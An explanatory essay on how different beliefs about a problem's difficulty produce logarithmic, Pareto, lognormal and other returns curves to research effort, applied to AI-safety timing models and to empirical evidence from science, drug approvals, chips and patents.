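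A single guess at a problem's difficulty can also lead people to work on it too little, if they guess that it is too hard to solve and ignore the possibility that it is easier.

The all-or-nothing view also depends on having a fixed deadline. Suppose the difficulty is known to be 20,000 researcher-years, the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year, and there is no deadline. A campaign of 4,000 extra researcher-years then brings the solution forward by four years, even though it does not solve the problem by itself. If there is a deadline but its date is unknown, the campaign helps if the deadline falls between the new solution date and the original one. Uncertainty about the deadline can therefore make returns gradual even when planners know the difficulty exactly.

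### Logarithms from search

Logarithmic returns also appear in models of search, without any assumption about a problem's difficulty. Suppose a researcher generates n ideas independently and can always recognise the best one. Let X be the quality of a single idea, and let M(s) be the average value of e^(sX) for a positive number s. If M(s) is finite, the expected quality of the best idea is at most

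(ln n + ln M(s)) / s.

The proof has three steps. First, e^(s × expected best quality) is at most the average of e^(s × best quality), because the exponential function curves upwards. Second, the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, so this average is at most n × M(s). Third, taking logarithms and dividing by s gives the bound. For a fixed s, each doubling of n raises the bound by the same amount.

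If quality follows a normal distribution, choosing the best value of s gives a tighter bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. This is 2.1 for ten ideas, 3.0 for a hundred and 3.7 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The bound does not apply if M(s) is infinite for every positive s, which happens when quality follows a power law and rare ideas are enormously better than the rest. The quality of the best of n ideas can then grow as a power of n, provided the researcher can recognise the best one.

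*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a similar result for planning. A planner who considers every possible sequence of steps has to search a tree that branches at each step, so looking one step further ahead multiplies the work. If each extra step improves the plan by the same amount, returns to the work are logarithmic. Good rules of thumb can remove many branches, but the remaining tree usually still grows exponentially.

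Timing models use the chance of solving a problem, so applying these results about answer quality requires a belief about how good the answer has to be. Suppose the chance that an idea exceeds quality q is e^(−q), so finding one that good takes about e^q ideas. If planners think the required quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 12, their prior for the number of ideas needed is log-uniform from about 150 to 160,000, which gives the box model. If quality is instead normally distributed, a uniform prior on the required quality makes the chance of success flatten faster than a logarithm as the number of ideas grows.

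Tests of AI models measure something closer to the chance of success, because a model's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows scores rising in an S-shape as models use more computing power to answer. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the curve is nearly straight, but the curve has to level off before 100%. Repeated attempts at a single question would produce only a short straight stretch. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the chance of at least one success goes from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. The questions would have to vary widely in difficulty to produce a straight stretch over many orders of magnitude.

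## Which other curves could link effort to success?

The logarithmic curve belongs to a family of curves that differ in how fast the marginal chance of success changes as work accumulates. The fall-off exponent, β, measures that speed. If the marginal chance f(x) is proportional to x^(−β), where x is cumulative effort, doubling x divides the marginal chance by 2^β. It stays the same when β is 0, halves when β is 1 and drops to a quarter when β is 2. A negative β means increasing returns, where each researcher-year adds more to the chance of success than the one before.

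On many curves β changes as effort grows. At a total of x, its value is

β(x) = −x f′(x) / f(x),

where f′(x) is the slope of the marginal chance. Put simply, β is the percentage by which the marginal chance falls when cumulative effort rises by 1%.

The exponent β also reflects how difficult a planner thinks the problem is. Where β is constant, each tenfold range of difficulty is 10^(1−β) times as likely as the one below it, so β is 1 if the planner thinks all the ranges are equally likely and lower if they think harder ones are more likely. Failure so far does not change β at larger totals of effort, because it raises the marginal chance of success at all of them by the same factor.

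### Linear, power and Pareto curves

A belief spread evenly over researcher-years gives linear returns, with β equal to 0. A power curve lies between linear and logarithmic returns. Its formula is

F(x) = (x/b)^(1−β),

where b is the largest possible difficulty and β is between 0 and 1. If b is 100,000 researcher-years and β is 0.5, the chance of a solution is 10% at 1,000, 32% at 10,000 and 100% at 100,000. Each tenfold range is about three times as likely as the one below it, so these planners expect the problem to be near the hard end of what they consider possible.

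Duplicated work can produce the same curve. Suppose returns are linear in useful work, but researchers repeat each other's work so often that useful work grows only as the square root of labour. The chance of a solution then grows as the square root of labour, so β is 0.5. More generally, if useful work grows as labour to the power p, an exponent of β for useful work becomes 1 − p(1 − β) for labour. Duplication makes p less than 1, so it moves any exponent other than 1 closer to 1.

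A Pareto curve falls off faster than a logarithmic one. Planners with a Pareto belief think each tenfold range is less likely than the one below it, and they set no upper limit on difficulty. If a is the lowest possible difficulty, the formula is

F(x) = 1 − (a/x)^α,

and β is 1 + α. With α equal to 1, the chance of a solution is 50% at twice the lowest difficulty and 90% at ten times.

A Pareto belief can come from a success rate that is constant but unknown. Suppose every researcher-year has the same chance of producing the solution, and planners initially consider every value of that chance equally likely. After z researcher-years of failure, the probability that the problem will still be unsolved after a total of x is z/x, which is a Pareto belief with α equal to 1. This is a continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds from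 the record of past trials. Giving low success rates more weight makes α smaller. As α approaches zero, the belief approaches Jaynes's complete ignorance of the rate, and returns become logarithmic. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a Coefficient Giving report on forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds severe problems with Laplace's rule and replaces its uniform prior with a more flexible family, the beta distributions.

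Under a Pareto belief, the first tenfold range has probability 1 − 10^(−α), so planners are ignorant enough to pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test only if α is at most about 0.15. The exponent β is then between 1 and 1.15, which makes returns close to logarithmic. Under Laplace's rule, the first tenfold range has 90% of the probability, which is far too much to pass the test.

Fallenstein and Mennen defended the Pareto distribution with Laplace's rule, dimensional analysis and a connection to stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities are added. In a passage that appears in *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they concluded that short-term strategies deserve much more emphasis under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, if a field is 60 years old and α is 1, the median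 wait is another 60 years, but there is a 25% chance of waiting less than 20. With a normal distribution that has the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance would be about 2%.

Their Pareto distribution describes the years until the path to AGI is clear. Years are proportional to research effort only if the field stays the same size, in which case β for effort is 2 when α is 1. If cumulative effort instead doubles every decade, the same α gives a β of about 1.5 when the field is 60 years old and 1.2 when it is 120. A Pareto belief about dates can therefore imply nearly logarithmic returns to effort.

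### The next researcher-year and later ones

Pareto and logarithmic returns are easy to confuse because both lead to formulas containing 1/z, where z is the number of researcher-years spent so far. Under a Pareto belief, if the first z researcher-years fail, the next succeeds with probability α/z. Cotton-Barratt called this "broadly in line" with the box model, where the probability is 1/(z ln(b/z)).

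A model with a deadline needs the marginal chance at a larger future total, judged from what planners know today. Under a Pareto belief, this chance at a total of x is

αz^α / x^(1+α).

Suppose α is 1 and 1,000 researcher-years have failed. The next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. For a future total of 8,000, the simpler formula, α/z, gives 1 in 8,000, which is the chance that planners would assign to the next researcher-year after all 8,000 had failed. Today they think there is only a 1 in 8 chance that the work will get that far without success, so the marginal chance at that total, as judged today, is 1 in 8 multiplied by 1 in 8,000, or 1 in 64,000.

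The same switch matters less in the box model. With 1,000 failures so far and an upper bound of 100,000, the marginal chance at a total of 8,000 is 1 in 37,000 judged from today, or 1 in 20,000 judged after 8,000 failures. Under a Pareto belief, the marginal chance falls in proportion to 1/x only if planners keep updating on failure, while in the box model it does so only if they judge every total from the same date.

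### A constant chance of success

If planners know the chance λ that each researcher-year will succeed, only luck is uncertain. The formula is

F(x) = 1 − e^(−λx),

and β is λx, so the exponent starts at zero and grows without limit. With λ equal to 1 in 10,000, returns are almost linear at 1,000 researcher-years, where β is 0.1 and the chance of a solution is about 10%. At 10,000, β reaches 1 and the chance is 63%. At 50,000, β is 5 and less than 1% of the original uncertainty remains.

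These planners already knew the success rate, so they learn nothing from failure. However many researcher-years have failed, the next one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The marginal chance is still lower at larger future totals, because someone may have solved the problem by then.

Models of catastrophic risk often use this curve but treat safety as a matter of degree. They assume that each unit of work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, so F(x) is the fraction of the removable risk that work has eliminated.

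### Recent models of AI risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligent AI system. In his basic model, the probability of catastrophe at launch falls by a constant percentage each year. If the initial probability is p₀ and safety work reduces it by a fraction g each year, the probability after t years is

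p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g).

For example, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is 18% after one year and 7% after ten.

This is a constant-rate curve in calendar time, and the formula does not include the number of researchers. If that number stays the same each year, it is also a constant-rate curve in effort. But if cumulative effort doubles every decade, each doubling multiplies the risk by 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which gives a Pareto curve in effort with α about 1.5 and β about 2.5. Returns that look steady from year to year can therefore fall much faster with effort than logarithmic returns do.

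Bostrom also has a version in which the annual rate changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, so progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, he expects weeks to months of very rapid progress, because researchers can test the system and use it to help with the work. About a year of fast progress follows. Progress then returns to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years, and becomes very slow as researchers run out of tractable problems. To find the remaining risk, he multiplies the rate in each stage by the length of that stage, adds the results, and puts the sum in the exponent.

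The marginal value of work can rise sharply on this curve. Suppose work cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year for five years, then by half in the first year with the finished system, and then by a tenth a year again. No single value of β describes this path, on which work removes about 8 percentage points of risk over the first five years, about 6 in the sixth year, and about 0.6 in the seventh.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a constant-rate curve in spending and adds a level of risk that no amount of money can remove. With X for society's total spending, the remaining risk is

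(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−λX),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones treats all three numbers as very uncertain. He lets φ range from 0 to 1, and the part eliminated by a year's GDP range from nothing to 99%.

This curve is nearly linear over modest budgets. Spending 1% of GDP annually for ten years would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.967%, and a second 1% of GDP would reduce it by 93% as much as the first. At those levels β is about 0.07 to 0.14. In Jones's baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP annually, where β is about 1.1. His curve also starts from zero spending, so earlier work doesn't affect the value of the next dollar, which on a logarithmic curve depends mainly on how much has already been spent.

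Some newer models combine two curves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) multiplies the monthly hazard of losing control of AI by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, half of the learning at the normal level of safety research needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power the lab gives to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

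The two curves together come close to logarithmic returns for part of the range. With Gan's baseline values and an unchanged 18-month development schedule, β for the hazard at the end of the period is about 0.9 when safety gets 5% of computing power. It passes 1 at about 8% and reaches 1.3 at 20%. These β values depend on a learning rate that Gan fitted to another group's risk judgments. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), he acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

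Uncertainty about that rate makes the curve fall off more slowly. If safety work is equally likely to reduce risk by 5% or 20% a year, the expected risk falls by 12.5% in the first year but by only 7.6% in the tenth, because by then most of the remaining expected risk comes from the 5% case. Gan's companion paper instead handles the uncertainty by considering what a regulator can guarantee at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

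### The lognormal curve

Planners often have a rough best guess at a problem's difficulty and think that larger errors in either direction are less likely. Their belief is lognormal if it forms a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of difficulty. Such a belief arises naturally when difficulty is the product of many independent uncertain factors, such as the number of ideas researchers must try and the time each one takes.

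With μ for the logarithm of the median difficulty and σ for the standard deviation of ln D, the marginal chance is proportional to

(1/x) × e^(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²).

The 1/x alone would give logarithmic returns. The other factor is the height of the bell curve, which rises until x reaches the median and then falls. Including its slope gives

β(x) = 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ².

Returns are therefore exactly logarithmic only at the median. β is less than 1 below the median, because the next doubling moves effort towards the most likely levels of difficulty, and greater than 1 above it, because effort has already passed those levels.

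Suppose the median is 100,000 researcher-years and σ is one order of magnitude, so that about two thirds of the probability lies between 10,000 and a million.

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | β | Chance of a solution | Chance added by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2% | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 16% | 8 points |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 50% | 12 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.43 | 84% | 6 points |

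If planners think a problem is hard compared with the effort so far, its marginal returns fall more slowly than logarithmic returns would. Between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, the marginal chance of success in this example falls by a factor of 2.2, from about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 95,000, whereas logarithmic returns would reduce it tenfold. So two planners with equally wide uncertainty can have very different exponents because one thinks the problem is harder.

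The 30% test requires a σ of 1.3 orders of magnitude, so a σ of one order is slightly too narrow. With 1.3 orders, β is 0.74 one order below the median and 0.49 two orders below. Under a lognormal belief, the marginal chance falls from one total to a larger one by a factor equal to their ratio raised to the power β, with β taken at their geometric mean. For 1,000 and 8,000 researcher-years, the geometric mean is about 2,800. If the median is 10,000 and σ is 1.3 orders, β there is 0.86, and 8^0.86 gives the sixfold difference in the previous section's table.

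When ln x is below μ − σ², β is negative and returns increase. If σ is one order of magnitude, this threshold is at 1/200 of the median effort, where the chance of a solution is only 1%, so planners can usually ignore the region of increasing returns. If σ corresponds to a factor of two, returns increase until effort reaches about 60% of the median, when the chance of a solution is already about 24%. The curve then has a clear S-shape, which gets steeper and approaches a step as σ shrinks further.

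### S-curves and steps

A logistic curve describes planners who can estimate the difficulty fairly well in researcher-years. It has the formula

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where m is the best guess and a larger k means more confidence in it. The exponent is kx(2F(x) − 1), which is negative before m, zero at m and positive after it. With a best guess of 10,000 researcher-years and k equal to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a solution rises from 12% at 8,000 to 88% at 12,000. At 1,000 it is about 1 in 8,000, so an early deadline at that total would leave almost no hope.

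An S-shape on a logarithmic axis is a different matter. The AI test scores in the previous section formed an S when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, which does not mean that returns ever increased. The corresponding logistic curve is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + (m/x)^k),

and its β runs from 1 − k at very low effort to 1 + k at very high effort. If k is 0.5, the exponent is always between 0.5 and 1.5. This curve has diminishing returns throughout, although it looks like an S on the logarithmic axis.

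If planners know the difficulty exactly, the marginal chance is zero everywhere except at the step, so β has no useful value.

Planners who are unsure which curve applies can average the curves, weighting each by how likely they think it is. The combined β is then an average of the curves' β values, weighted by how much each curve contributes to the marginal chance. At large totals, the curve that falls off most slowly contributes most. Suppose planners give equal weight to the box from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years and to a constant success rate of 1 in 1,000 per researcher-year. The combined β is 1.0 at 1,000 researcher-years, rises to 2.0 at 3,000, and falls to 1.1 at 8,000. By then the constant-rate curve contributes almost nothing, because success at that rate would probably have come earlier.

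### Problems with several parts or several approaches

The curve linking effort to success depends on how the parts of a problem combine, even if the belief about each part stays the same. Let u be the chance that researchers have solved a given piece, or that a given approach has worked. If a solution needs n independent pieces, the chance that they have solved them all is u^n. If any one of n independent approaches is enough, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − u)^n.

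| Chance for each piece, u | All three parts needed | Any one of three approaches enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 66% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 34% | 97% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

When all three parts are necessary, early progress adds very little. Raising u from 10% to 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 22. When any one approach is enough, the first increase adds 22 points and the second adds 0.7.

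Logarithmic returns on each piece of a problem do not produce logarithmic returns on the whole problem. Suppose a problem has three pieces, each with a difficulty between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years and logarithmic returns within that range, and researchers divide their effort equally. If all three pieces are necessary, marginal returns rise until each has received about 740 researcher-years. They then diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns, with a β of 0.13 at 1,000 researcher-years per piece and 0.57 at 10,000. If any one piece is enough, they diminish faster than logarithmic returns, with a β of 1.4 at 1,000 researcher-years per piece and 1.9 at 10,000.

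Equal division wastes effort once one part is finished. If researchers move to the remaining parts, the total effort needed is the sum of the three difficulties instead of three times the largest. This reduces the total by at most a factor of three, which is small compared with a range of three orders of magnitude.

Both formulas also assume that the pieces are independent. If the three parts tend to be hard or easy together, solving one is evidence that the others can be solved too. If the difficulties are identical, the chance of solving all three parts is u, and so is the chance that at least one of three approaches works. If one necessary part contains nearly all of the difficulty, the returns curve for the whole problem is close to that part's curve.

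### The curves compared

The last column shows how many times larger the marginal chance is at 1,000 researcher-years than at 8,000, using the example values in brackets. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Curve | Belief about difficulty | F(x) | β | Marginal chance at 1,000 relative to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every researcher-year up to b is equally likely | x/b | 0 | 1 |
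| Power | Harder tenfold ranges are more likely, up to b | (x/b)^(1−β) | Constant, between 0 and 1 | 2.8 (β = 0.5) |
| Logarithmic | Every tenfold range from a to b is equally likely | ln(x/a) / ln(b/a) | 1 | 8 |
| Pareto | Easier tenfold ranges are more likely, with no upper bound | 1 − (a/x)^α | 1 + α | 64 (α = 1) |
| Constant chance | Each researcher-year has a known chance λ of success | 1 − e^(−λx) | λx | 2.0 (λ = 1/10,000) |
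| Lognormal | A bell curve on a logarithmic scale | Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ² | 2.0 (median 100,000, σ one order of magnitude) |
| Logistic | A bell-shaped curve around a best guess m in researcher-years | 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x−m))) | kx(2F(x) − 1) | 0.001 (m = 10,000, k = 1/1,000) |
| Step | The difficulty is exactly D | 0 below D, 1 from D onwards | Undefined | Undefined (both are zero if D = 10,000) |

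## Do research fields show logarithmic returns?

Cotton-Barratt separately argued in *Areas of endeavour* that the total benefit from a field with many problems, such as a branch of science, grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort. This claim concerns the field's output after the work is done, so it does not depend on anyone's uncertainty. He gave each problem a difficulty and a benefit, and assumed that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are worth neither more nor less than easier ones on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

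### Three ways to work through a field

Suppose a field has ten equally valuable problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish ten problems after 10 researcher-years, twenty after 110, thirty after 1,110 and forty after 11,110. Each roughly tenfold increase in effort adds ten solutions, so returns are logarithmic. Researchers would choose this order if they knew how hard each problem was but not how valuable its solution would be.

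If researchers knew both the benefit and the difficulty of each problem, they would start with the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort. They could set a cutoff for this ratio, solve every problem above it, and then lower it. Halving the cutoff lets them take on problems twice as hard for the same benefit. Total effort then doubles, and because each doubling of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, the extra benefit is the same each time. Returns are again logarithmic, except near the start and end of the field.

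Researchers who know nothing about the problems might divide their effort equally among all of them. They still solve the easiest problems first, but at any moment much of their effort goes into problems that remain unsolved. Cotton-Barratt expected researchers in real fields to have between no knowledge and full knowledge of the problems, so he tested equal division in a spreadsheet.

His test field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 1.05 times as hard as the last, with difficulties from 1 to about 125. Parallel work had solved 58 of them after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit should halve between those two points, but it fell only by a factor of about 1.4, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5. Starting with the easiest problems would have solved 80 after 1,000 units and 94 after 2,000, and the value of an extra unit would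 have almost exactly halved.

Returns to parallel work fall more slowly because each solved problem frees effort for the others. When Cotton-Barratt extended the list to 200 problems, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the logarithmic prediction. But about three quarters of the problems were still unsolved at that stage. Between 135,000 and 270,000 units, when few problems remained, the value again fell by a factor of only about 1.4. So the approximation depends on how close a field is to running out of problems. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this matters much in practice, since new questions arise in most fields as they grow. He thought the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, might be an exception.

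The assumption that benefit is unrelated to difficulty matters more. If problems ten times as hard are worth twice as much on average, solving the easiest first makes total benefit grow as effort to the power 0.3. Returns still diminish, but β is 0.7 instead of 1. The same kind of curve appears if benefits are equal but a field has more hard problems than easy ones. The theory therefore gives a logarithm only for a particular mix of problems, and whether real fields have that mix is an empirical question.

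### Counting discoveries

In 1978, Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Under exponential growth, each doubling of resources takes the same time, so it brings the same number of discoveries, and total discoveries grow with the logarithm of resources. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, used the same reasoning to estimate the value of extra research. If medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase in total research adds about 0.6 months, and each doubling adds about 14 months.

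Steady discovery is weak evidence for logarithmic returns, because other curves look similar over a limited period. If a field's total resources grow tenfold at a constant percentage rate, logarithmic returns imply that half of the new discoveries come in the first half of the period. If discoveries instead grow as resources to the power 0.2, 44% come in the first half. In a sample of 100 discoveries, chance moves this share by about five percentage points, so the sample is too small to distinguish the two curves. A square-root law is easier to rule out, because it would put only 36% of discoveries in the first half.

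The effects of time and effort are also hard to separate when both increase smoothly. If each discovery has to wait for the previous one, or for a new generation of instruments, discoveries could arrive steadily regardless of spending. Rescher attributed his law to the limits of instruments. That explanation fits physics better than mathematics, but Roland Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found no difference between the two in their nineteenth-century growth.

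Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce. His data supported Rescher's logarithmic law except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. On a square-root curve β is 0.5, so returns fall off more slowly in young fields. Even in the later phases, the relation between the logarithm of the workforce and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly. Cotton-Barratt thought the findings were consistent with his theory, which may not hold at the start of a field, but he was unsure whether the number of leading contributors is a good measure of progress.

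The result also depends on how good a discovery must be to count. Wagner-Döbler found that the higher the standard, the more slowly the count grew, and that new formulas, theorems and axioms showed constant or even increasing returns. Clancy reports a similar contrast for modern science in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The number of papers per author changed little through the twentieth century, which would mean linear returns if every paper counted equally. But by one count, exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences have become a smaller share of the population since about 1950.

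A high standard can create a steady count by itself, because historians who pick the ten best discoveries of every decade will find ten per decade whatever happens to science. Avoiding this requires comparing discoveries across decades. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried this in 2018 by asking scientists to choose the more important of two randomly selected Nobel-winning discoveries. According to Clancy, the answers gave no clear sign that discoveries have become more important since the 1940s. This weakens the objection that each discovery is bigger than it used to be, although scientists may need decades to recognise the importance of recent work.

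### Drug approvals

New drugs are easier to count than discoveries, because every drug sold in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. J. W. Scannell, in another essay for the OECD, reported that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold in the decades to 2010. In 2012, he and his co-authors had named this trend "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. Cotton-Barratt cited drugs in support of logarithmic returns, because the number of approvals had grown roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially. He added that the shortage of easy targets may not fully explain this pattern.

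Later figures fit logarithmic returns less well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, divided research spending by the wages of college graduates to estimate how many researchers it could have paid for. This measure of effort grew by 6.0% a year from 1970 to 2015, while approvals per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year. If cumulative effort grew at about the same rate as annual effort, β was 3.5/6.0, or about 0.6, compared with the value of 1 that logarithmic returns require.

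That estimate depends heavily on the final year. By 2007, approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11. If effort grew by 6% a year, it would have risen about ninefold by then, so an estimate ending in 2007 would put β at about 1.1. Approvals then recovered, and 2014 and 2015 were two of the best years on record.

Each new drug adds one to the count of approvals however many came before, so the measure does not build a logarithm into the result. But the count treats minor and major drugs as equal, and only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. Bloom and colleagues also cite work suggesting that companies increasingly repeat each other's failures, so some of the fall may come from duplicated work rather than harder problems.

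### When progress comes in percentages

In many industries, each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by about the same percentage, a pattern known as an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt derived this pattern from logarithmic returns by assuming that the effort to improve efficiency is proportional to production and that the effects of breakthroughs multiply. For example, two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost on their own cut it to a quarter together. Under these assumptions, each doubling of production brings the same number of breakthroughs and therefore the same percentage fall in cost.

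The same experience curve is a power law when costs are measured in dollars. If a product costs $100 at first and each doubling of production cuts that by 20%, the cost falls to $80, then $64, then about $51. It is proportional to production raised to the power −0.32. The savings shrink from $20 to $16 to about $13, so returns measured in dollars diminish faster than logarithmically, with a β of 1.32. The curve supports logarithmic returns only if each 20% cut counts as one unit of progress, in which case returns are exactly logarithmic.

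The same issue arises in the best-known study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant rate of exponential growth. They defined an idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas gives steady percentage growth, and they defined research productivity as the number of ideas per researcher. They acknowledged that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

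"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that US research productivity fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, because growth in total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from its labour and capital, slowed by less than a factor of two. In computer chips, transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

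Dividing their figure for the annual fall in research productivity by their figure for annual growth in effort gives an estimate of β, the fall-off exponent. As with drugs, this assumes that cumulative effort grew at about the same rate as annual effort.

| Field | What counts as one unit of output | Growth in effort per year | Fall in research productivity per year | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
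| US economy since the 1930s | A percentage gain in total factor productivity | 4.3% | 5.1% | 1.2 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | A percentage gain in transistor density | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1.0 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | One approved drug | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Listed US firms over three decades | A percentage gain in sales | 6.7% | 11.1% | 1.7 |

The figure for chips matches logarithmic returns if equal percentage gains in density count as equal output, because density grew at a steady percentage rate while effort grew exponentially. If each added transistor counted as one unit of output instead, returns would increase steeply, because density grew about five times as fast as effort and so rose roughly as the fifth power of effort. The figure for firms is the weakest evidence about research, because sales also depend on demand and competition.

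The model that Bloom and colleagues fit to their data shows why both descriptions work. Let A be the level of technology and S the research effort per year. The growth rate of A is αA^(−b)S, where α is a constant and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. (They call this exponent β, but it is not the fall-off exponent.) Solving the equation gives

A^b = A₀^b + bαx,

where A₀ is the starting level and x is cumulative effort since then. Once x is large, A is proportional to x^(1/b), which is a power law. Its logarithm, ln A, then rises by the same amount with every doubling of x. A power law for the level of technology is therefore a logarithmic law for its percentage gains.

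Bloom and colleagues estimated b at 3.4 for the US economy, 0.2 for chips and up to 7.2 for corn yields. Doubling cumulative research eventually raises productivity by about 23% if b is 3.4, and multiplies transistor density by 32 if b is 0.2. Using other wage series to estimate research effort lowers b to about 2.5 for the economy but leaves it at 0.2 for chips.

Similar data can lead to a different conclusion when progress is measured in absolute gains. Clancy gives a simplified example from US agriculture, where research effort stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Corn yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre, at a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per year. The yearly gain held steady, as expected with linear returns, but the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%.

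Medical research avoids this problem because Bloom and colleagues measured its output in years of life saved rather than percentage gains. They still found that productivity fell, but by how much depends on the measure of effort. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, productivity fell by 0.6% a year relative to scientific publications and by 5.7% a year relative to clinical trials. For two of their cancer measures, productivity rose substantially until the mid-1980s and then fell, so they suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first.

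### Patents and new fields

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, objected that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other things that may have changed. Fort and colleagues also pointed out that the exponent b can always match the data if it can differ between sectors and periods.

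They counted patents instead, using US Census records on firms from 1977 onwards. Real research spending in their data roughly tripled. If patents had followed logarithmic returns, the number granted each year would have stayed constant and patents per dollar would have fallen to about a third. Patents per dollar rose. They fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies had relied on, but quality-adjusted measures, which count citations from other firms or only the patents classed as breakthroughs, rose for those firms too.

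Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it changes its own research spending. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 by the 2010s, which means that doubling a firm's budget went with about 20% more patents at the start and about 39% more by the end. They do not claim that the spending caused the additional patents. The estimates also concern a firm's spending in a given period, while a returns curve for a field depends on all previous work in it.

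The rise in patents per dollar is harder to reconcile with logarithmic returns for research as a whole. But the mix of research changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% at the start of the period to 12% by the 2010s, while the share held by firms in information and professional services grew. Returns could have been logarithmic within each field while researchers moved to newer fields with easier problems. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel had made a related argument, summarised by Clancy, that most progress comes from new kinds of technology rather than improvements to old ones.

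Returns to a single firm can also rise without a rise in total output. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the marginal return to research spending in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also found that new ideas were making rivals' technology obsolete faster, so part of what one firm gained may have come at another's expense. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* concludes more broadly that researchers still produce valuable ideas at historical rates, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth.

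Most of this evidence shows diminishing returns when people count major discoveries or percentage improvements, but it does not show that the returns are specifically logarithmic. Counts of papers and patents suggest constant or increasing returns. Drug approvals fit values of β from about 0.6 to 1.1, depending on the final year. The closest fits to logarithmic returns, for chips and experience curves, depend on measuring progress in percentages.

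### One problem or many?

Even an exact law for fields would not give the chance of solving a particular problem before a deadline. But Cotton-Barratt thought the evidence from fields lends some support to his model of single problems. If the difficulties of problems in a field are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, the difficulty of a problem picked at random is equally likely to fall in any of them, which is the box model.

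However, the problem that planners care about may not be a random pick. In the earlier example of a field with 100 problems, if researchers solve the easiest first, they will have solved 80 after 1,000 units of effort, so a problem chosen at random has an 80% chance of being solved by then. But if planners know that their problem is one of the ten hardest, the chance is zero until total effort reaches about 1,600 units, then rises to 100% by about 2,600. Problems that remain unsolved after many attempts are likely to be harder than average, so the field's overall record could make planners too optimistic about them.

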